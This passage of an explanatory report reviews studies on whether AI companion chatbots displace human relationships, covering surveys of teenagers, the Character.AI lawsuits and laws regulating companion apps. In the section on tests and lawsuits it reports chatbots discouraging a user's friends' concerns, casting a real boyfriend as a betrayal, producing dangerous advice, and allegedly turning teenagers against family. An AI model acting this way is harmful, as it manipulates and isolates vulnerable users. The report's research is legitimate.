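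The gap was wider among people who were more willing to confide in the chatbot, and among heavier users. These two findings are less certain because they rely on the question about people's main reason, and only about 130 people gave companionship as theirs. Neither finding was statistically significant when the researchers used people's descriptions instead.

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. People may get into the habit of turning to chatbots instead of other people, and feel worse as a result. Or people who already feel bad may seek company from chatbots and confide in them more. The donated chats suggest that the second explanation accounts for at least some of the gap. Some users wrote about childhood trauma or foster parents who had called them "bad", troubles that clearly came before Character.AI. The gap also shrank to 0.22 when the researchers controlled for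 how many friends and relatives people could confide in, instead of how intensively they used the app.

In this study, people with fewer confidants were more likely to use Character.AI mainly for companionship, but the researchers found no evidence that the gap in well-being depended on how many confidants people had. Heavier use in general went with higher well-being, and this link was strongest among people with small networks. The university's announcement, Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), differs from the paper on both points. It attributes the lower well-being to users with limited social networks who seek emotional support, and it links intense use by people with small networks to poor well-being.

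The result still weighs against the idea that AI companions make up for missing friends. If they did, companionship use should have been linked to better outcomes among people with few confidants than among people with many.

Time spent with a chatbot is a poor predictor of loneliness. *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) surveyed 404 people who used companion chatbots at least weekly. People who had longer sessions were slightly lonelier (r = 0.10), but the link was no longer significant (β = 0.06) once the researchers accounted for personality, social ties and problematic use, such as losing control over the habit. Two other links were much stronger: people who were more neurotic were lonelier (β = 0.36), and people with more social ties were less lonely (β = −0.32).

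Controlling for social ties can hide displacement. If chatbots leave people with fewer friends, comparing people who have the same number of friends removes that effect. Liu and colleagues therefore tested whether longer sessions were linked to greater loneliness through fewer social ties, and found almost no indirect link (0.0007). They found a small one through problematic use (0.018).

They also used software to sort the participants into seven profiles:

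| Profile | Share of users | Chatbot use | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-adjusted moderate users | 23.0% | Average | Low |
| Fulfilled dependent users | 18.3% | High | Below average |
| Lonely light users | 14.6% | Average | High |
| Lonely moderate users | 13.6% | Average | High |
| AI-wary light users | 11.9% | Average to low | Low |
| Socially challenged frequent users | 10.9% | Average frequency, short sessions | High |
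| Disengaged light users | 7.7% | Minimal | Average |

The fulfilled dependent users and the lonely moderate users had the highest levels of problematic use, but very different social lives. The fulfilled dependent users had adequate social ties and said that chatbots had improved their dealings with people, while the lonely moderate users socialised little and preferred chatbots to people. Chatbots may have affected the two groups differently, or the groups may have differed from the start, and a single survey is not enough to tell which.

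The profiles also overlap. A silhouette score measures how much better people fit their own group than the nearest alternative, on a scale from −1 to 1. Here it was −0.04, so the average participant fitted another profile about equally well.

### Whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first

Repeated surveys can at least show the order in which things change. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year. They measured loneliness in two ways, and the results differed:

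- **A single question about emotional isolation.** People who felt more isolated went on to use chatbots more for company, and people who increased this use felt more isolated four months later.
- **A broader measure of social connection.** People who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later drop in connection.

Both measures thus support selection, but only the single question about isolation supports harm. Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that the broader measure reflects a stable view of oneself, which chatbot use would be unlikely to change, whereas feelings of isolation shift more easily. That is plausible, but a single question is also more affected by passing moods and misreadings, because there are no other answers to average it with. Such random error usually hides a link rather than creating one, so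 it doesn't account for the result. The greater worry is that the analysis was exploratory. When researchers try several measures and one gives a striking result, that result needs repeating, and Folk and Dunn urge caution for this reason.

Even if chatbot use came before isolation, something else could have caused both. For example, a failing marriage might lead someone to use a chatbot months before the separation leaves them isolated. The study's design therefore does not support the Association for Psychological Science's report that chatbot use "led to" isolation. Because both measures concern feelings, the study also cannot show whether anyone saw less of other people.

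Yuan and colleagues tried to reduce selection bias by comparing Replika users with similar people who did not use it. They collected Reddit posts by 1,984 Replika users from the year before and the year after each user's first post in a Replika forum. They matched these users with two other groups: people who posted about the voice assistants Alexa and Google Assistant, and people who posted in forums about films and cute animals. They matched people on how often they posted, the words they used and how much distress they had expressed beforehand, then compared how the groups changed.

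Software detected more loneliness and suicidal thoughts in the Replika users' posts, relative to both comparison groups. The difference in loneliness arose mainly because the other groups' scores fell, by 0.30 and 0.47 on the study's measure of change, while the Replika users' score rose by only 0.03. The result for suicidal thoughts is more troubling because the Replika users' own score rose by 0.12 while the others' fell.

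The main weakness of the study by Yuan and colleagues is its timing. A first post in a Replika forum is not the first use of Replika, and some people may have used the app happily for months and posted only when something went wrong. The researchers found their users through posts from January 2023 onwards, a period that includes the removal of erotic role-play that February. The data for the year after the first post also seem to include posts in the Replika forums, where loneliness is a common subject. Matching people on their past posts can't account for a bereavement or a breakup they never mentioned, and the researchers accept that their study does not establish causation.

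### Time spent with other people

Displacement concerns contact with people, which most of these studies did not measure. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Living with AI Companions*, surveying 1,182 Character.AI users and 439 of them again about a year later. The team recruited people by the same rules as in its earlier study of Character.AI, and the two samples probably overlap, so the studies do not independently confirm each other.

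People who used Character.AI more intensively at the start tended to do so a year later (β = 0.43), although 108 of the 439 had stopped using it. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described their chatbots in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. Some people evidently start for another reason and later come to use chatbots for companionship, so a person's original motive does not reliably predict later use.

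The second survey asked how much time people had spent with others in person each day over the past week. Heavier chatbot use went with less in-person time (β = −0.17), and more in-person time went with higher well-being (β = 0.14). Multiplying the two gives the indirect association between chatbot use and well-being:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.024

A person whose chatbot use is one standard deviation above average would be expected to have 0.17 standard deviations less in-person time and, as a result, well-being 0.024 standard deviations lower. The spread of the answers implies that one standard deviation of well-being was about 1.4 points on the 1-to-7 scale, so this difference is tiny, about 0.03 points.

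In Zhang and colleagues' data, lower in-person time accounts for less than a third of the association between heavier use and lower well-being. The total association is about −0.084 standard deviations, of which in-person time accounts for 0.024. The other 0.06 remained after the researchers accounted for in-person time. They conclude that in-person time mainly explains the association because this remainder was not statistically significant (p = 0.074), but narrowly missing significance does not show that the remaining association is zero.

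A more basic problem is that the researchers did not ask about in-person time in the first survey. They know that heavier users spent less time with people at the end of the year, but not whether that time had fallen since the beginning. As in the MIT trial, an outside event could explain the pattern. Losing an office job, for example, would reduce someone's time with people, since the question includes colleagues, and leave more time for Character.AI. The multiplication gives the same result whether chatbots reduce contact or lack of contact leads people to use chatbots.

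Two other results from the study fit this alternative. Use at the start of the year had no significant direct link with well-being at the end. The researchers also simulated use at points between the surveys, and the more weight they gave to the earlier measurement, the weaker the link between simulated use and final well-being. Both results would be expected if a person's current circumstances affect both use and well-being, but they would also be expected if chatbots did harm that faded quickly. Displacement remains plausible because people who gave up AI in the deactivation trial saw others more often, though most of them had used ChatGPT for work rather than company.

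Dropout adds further uncertainty, because 62.9% of the original participants did not complete the second survey. Most of them had left Prolific, the paid-study website used to recruit them, so the researchers could not contact them. That is less worrying than if they had quit because of the survey's subject, but heavier users and people with higher well-being were still less likely to return. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 among all 1,182 people in the first survey and 4.41 among the 439 who completed the second. Because these averages cover different groups, the fall is not evidence that users became less satisfied.

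The researchers corrected for dropout by estimating each person's chance of returning and adjusting the results. The correction relies on what they knew about people at the start, so it cannot fully account for what happened to them later. The follow-up would miss someone who gained confidence from Character.AI, found a partner and gave up online surveys, as well as someone who had become too withdrawn to answer.

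## Teenagers: use, social skills, lawsuits and restrictions

The main trials and follow-up studies recruited adults, who had already learned to make and keep friends. Many people worry most about displacement among teenagers because they are still learning to do this. There is less evidence about them, and most of it comes from surveys that questioned each teenager once.

### How many teenagers have an AI companion

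The best-known figures come from Robb and Mann's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a report for Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns on children and technology. In its nationally representative survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted in April and May 2025, 72% had used an AI companion at least once, 52% used one at least a few times a month, and 13% used one daily.

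The survey described AI companions to teenagers as "like digital friends or characters" they could talk with at any time. It gave Character.AI and Replika as examples, counted ChatGPT and Claude if teenagers used them as companions, and excluded homework helpers. *One-Third of Teens Are as ‘Satisfied’ Talking to a Chatbot* (Klein, 2025) reports that Robb still wondered whether some teenagers had counted ordinary chatbot use.

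Far fewer teenagers described anything like a relationship. When the survey asked how they used or saw AI companions, 46% chose "a tool or program" and 33% chose at least one social use:

| Social use | Share of all teenagers |
|---|---|
| Conversation or social practice | 18% |
| Emotional or mental health support | 12% |
| Role-play | 12% |
| Friend or best friend | 9% |
| Romance or flirting | 8% |

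So the share of American teenagers who regarded an AI as a friend was nearer 9% than 72%.

A Danish study shows even more clearly how much the wording matters. *Do chatbots fill a social void?* (Dolan, 2025) describes Arthur Bran Herbener and Malene Flensborg Damholdt's survey of 1,599 students at 15 high schools. Of these, 234 (14.6%) said they had had a "friend-like" conversation with a chatbot in the past month. The students' own descriptions showed that most of these conversations were practical, and only 39 students (2.4%) had used a chatbot for company or emotional support. Those 39 were lonelier than other students and felt less supported. They tended to turn to the chatbot when they were lonely or in a bad mood, which fits the idea that lonelier students seek out chatbots but doesn't rule out harm.

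### Time with friends

In the American survey, 80% of the 758 teenagers who had used AI companions spent more time with friends than with the AI, 13% spent about equal time, and 6% spent more time with the AI. Only 10% of teenagers found conversations with AI more satisfying than those with friends. The "one-third" in some headlines also includes the 21% who found them about equally satisfying. In *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), Common Sense Media's chief executive, James Steyer, presented the survey as evidence of a generation replacing human relationships, which is a stronger claim than these figures support.

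These answers don't rule out displacement either. A girl who used to spend three hours a day with friends, and now spends two with them and one with Character.AI, would still say she spends more time with friends than with the chatbot. Some evidence also suggests that teenagers confide in AI instead of people. A third of users had chosen to discuss something important with an AI companion rather than a person, though half of them had done so only once or twice. *Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support* (Moore, Kelly and Dvir, 2026) cites a study in which 63% of teenagers and young adults who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody about it. Without the chatbot, some of them might have talked to a parent, and others might have kept quiet.

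In November 2026, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published a survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 33% used AI as a companion and around 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. These shares add up to 126%, so at least 26% of respondents, or roughly four in five of those who used AI as a companion, must have had both.

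Having both an AI companion and a close friend is therefore normal, but this doesn't show whether AI displaces friends. Someone can keep one strong friendship while losing touch with several weaker ones, and the survey did not measure respondents' friendships before they used AI. Respondents with online-only friends were more likely to use AI for company, and those who used it for company were lonelier. The researchers caution that they can't tell which came first, or whether AI supplements human relationships or substitutes for them.

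Time with chatbots may also replace other screen time rather than time with friends. In the same survey, 72% said they scrolled through short videos and posts, and six in ten said they often or always did so when they felt lonely.

Younger children show a similar link with loneliness. For *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), Common Sense Media surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of those who used AI daily, 54% felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. "AI" here included search summaries and writing assistants, so the gap is not specific to companions. Among children who found it harder to make friends, 48% discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, compared with 31% of those who found it easy. According to the report, the link with loneliness could arise because lonely children are more likely to turn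 to AI, or because AI displaces healthier ways of coping.

Some children may have little human contact for chatbots to displace. In a survey of 1,000 children aged 9 to 17 by the nonprofit Internet Matters, 12% said they talked to chatbots because they had nobody else to talk to, according to Futurism.

### Do AI companions weaken social skills?

The argument that chatbots replace human relationships starts from how teenagers learn social skills. Friends disagree with them, turn down invitations and take offence, so teenagers gradually learn to compromise, apologise and cope with rejection. A chatbot that nearly always agrees and never leaves gives them no reason to learn any of this. The paediatrician Jason Nagata argues in OPB's *Teens are having disturbing interactions with chatbots* (2025) that teenagers who interact only with agreeable computers don't develop empathy or learn to read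 body language or negotiate differences. Scientific American's *Teens Are Flocking to AI Chatbots. Is this Healthy?* adds that an AI companion won't teach a teenager how to cope when a friend drops them for a new best friend.

The argument depends on two further assumptions. The first is that time with the chatbot replaces time with other teenagers. Someone who still sees friends every day still has disagreements to learn from. The second is that teenagers come to expect the chatbot's agreeableness from people too. Nagata's warning is most persuasive for teenagers who have little other company, and the surveys suggest that such teenagers are a minority.

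The opposing view is that a patient chatbot lets shy teenagers practise conversations they would otherwise avoid. In Robb and Mann's survey, 39% of users said they had applied in real life a skill they had practised with an AI companion. The most common was starting conversations (18%), while 11% mentioned apologising or resolving conflicts. This suggests chatbots can provide some practice in repairing relationships, although more teenagers use them to practise approaching people. But the survey did not measure whether teenagers had become better at these skills, and 60% did not practise social skills with AI at all.

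In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that software had judged likely to be by people aged 13 to 17. Some users used a chatbot to practise relationships or explore who they were. Others described using it in place of people, or neglecting school and friends. Some felt guilt or grief even though they knew the chatbot was artificial. The researchers could not verify anyone's age. They had also searched for posts about attachment and overuse, so the collection can't show how common these problems are.

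Parents and teenagers also seem to notice different kinds of displacement. *What Parents Can See* (2026) compared posts in Reddit forums for each group and found that parents and teenagers discussed displacement at a similar rate, roughly 9%. Parents mostly described their child talking to them less. Teenagers described losing contact with people more broadly; one wrote, "I don't tell my parents or my friends anything, only ChatGPT". A parent who still has good conversations with their child could therefore miss that the child is withdrawing from friends.

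No published study appears to have measured teenagers' social skills before they began using AI companions and again years later. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* (Hu, 2026) comes closest in design. It surveyed 1,200 students in China three times, about eight weeks apart. But the participants were in college, and the study measured loneliness and anxiety about social situations rather than social skills. A student can be anxious and still handle an argument well. The experiment in which rehearsing with AI made people more likely to have a difficult conversation is encouraging, but it does not show how years of daily companionship would affect a 13-year-old.

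### What testers found when they posed as teenagers

Much of the pressure to restrict AI companions came from tests of the apps. In 2025, Common Sense Media and a Stanford University mental health lab published a risk assessment in which testers posed as teenagers on Character.AI, Nomi and Replika. Some companion apps required users to be adults but relied on them to state their own age. According to Robb and Mann's summary, the apps readily produced sexual material, offensive stereotypes and dangerous advice, including a recipe for napalm. Common Sense Media concluded that nobody under 18 should use AI companions.

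When a tester said that friends were worried about how much she talked to her AI companion, it told her not to let other people's opinions decide how much the two of them talked. Another companion treated a relationship with a real boyfriend as a betrayal.

Tests like these show that a teenager could receive such replies, but not how often teenagers do, because the testers chose risky subjects and pursued them. The audit of replies to goodbyes could estimate a rate because it sampled each app in the same way. Robb and Mann's survey gives a rough idea of frequency. In it, 34% of users had felt uncomfortable with something an AI companion said or did, but only 6% said this happened frequently. "Uncomfortable" could refer to anything from an odd joke to a sexual advance.

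### The lawsuits against Character.AI

Character.AI allowed users as young as 13. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its characters. Her complaint alleged that he had become withdrawn, spent more and more time alone in his room and left his school basketball team.

Two Texas families sued that December. One alleged that their 17-year-old son, who is autistic, had stopped talking to them, hidden in his room and become violent when they limited his screen time. According to their complaint, a chatbot had turned him against them and suggested that it could understand why some children kill their parents.

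In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed the startup's technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Texas, Colorado and New York. The companies did not disclose the terms.

Because of the settlements, no trial tested whether the chatbots had caused the withdrawal the families described. The order of events in the complaints fits displacement, but the onset of depression may also lead a teenager to withdraw from family and spend more time with a chatbot. The cases are a reason to take severe harm seriously, but they can't show how often it occurs among Character.AI's millions of users.

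Similar allegations have been made about general-purpose assistants. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had presented itself as the only one who understood him and had displaced his relationships with family and friends. OpenAI has denied responsibility.

### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November. Until then, it limited these conversations to two hours a day and lowered the limit over the following weeks. Teenagers could still use the app to make videos and stories. The company said under-18s made up less than a tenth of its users, a figure based partly on self-reported ages.

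The ban removed the product that the lawsuits were about, but a teenager who wants company can easily move to ChatGPT. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 40% of all children aged 9 to 17 named ChatGPT as the AI they used most. Researchers could find out whether such a ban increases contact with people by tracking how teenagers spend their time before and after they lose access.

### Laws on AI companions

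New York's AI companion law, which covers users of all ages, was the first in the United States to take effect. California's SB 243 followed two months later and adds protections for users the company knows are minors. In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would bar minors from using AI companions. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, drafted rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact with users emotionally.

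| Measure | Provisions relevant to dependence or displacement | Provisions on self-harm or sexual content | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | Reminders, at the start and every three hours, that the user is not talking to a person | A procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services | Took effect 5 November 2025 |
| California's SB 243 | For known minors, a reminder every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | A suicide-prevention procedure for all users; measures against sexually explicit content for known minors | Took effect 1 January 2026 |
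| GUARD Act (federal bill) | Age checks and a ban on AI companions for minors | Criminal penalties for chatbots that solicit sexual conduct from minors or encourage suicide | Introduced October 2025 |
| China's draft rules | No designing services to replace social interaction or induce dependence; a reminder after two hours; an easy exit | Human staff to take over when a user threatens suicide | Draft published December 2025 |

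The two state laws address self-harm more thoroughly than dependence. Under SB 243, companies must also report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year from July 2027, and people harmed by a violation can sue. Neither law requires companies to check whether users are losing touch with other people. The break reminders also come late. One parent quoted in *What Parents Can See* described a child talking to Character.AI for three hours a night, so the first reminder would come as the child was finishing. Reminding users that the chatbot is artificial is unlikely to help much either, because the users in Namvarpour and colleagues' study knew this and still became attached.

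California's legislature also passed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, sexual conduct or other harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, arguing that its restrictions were so broad they might amount to a ban on minors using such products.

Of the four measures, only China's draft would have explicitly prohibited companies from aiming to replace social interaction. It would also have required them to watch for signs of dependence and intervene, and to get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to minors. It would have forbidden services that imitate older users' relatives. The requirement for an easy exit addresses manipulative replies to goodbyes. A ban on aiming to replace social interaction is harder to enforce, because a company can make a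 chatbot as engaging as possible without intending to replace anyone's friends.

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from engagement, test for harm to children and enforce age limits. The orders are part of a study and do not accuse the companies of breaking the law. They could produce company data that outside researchers lack on how minors use chatbots over time, but not data on how often those minors see friends.

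A ban like the one in the GUARD Act would prevent displacement by AI companions if companies could enforce it, but it would also stop shy teenagers from practicing conversation with them. Some children told Internet Matters that they had nobody but a chatbot to talk to, and the ban's effect on them would depend on whether anyone took the chatbot's place.
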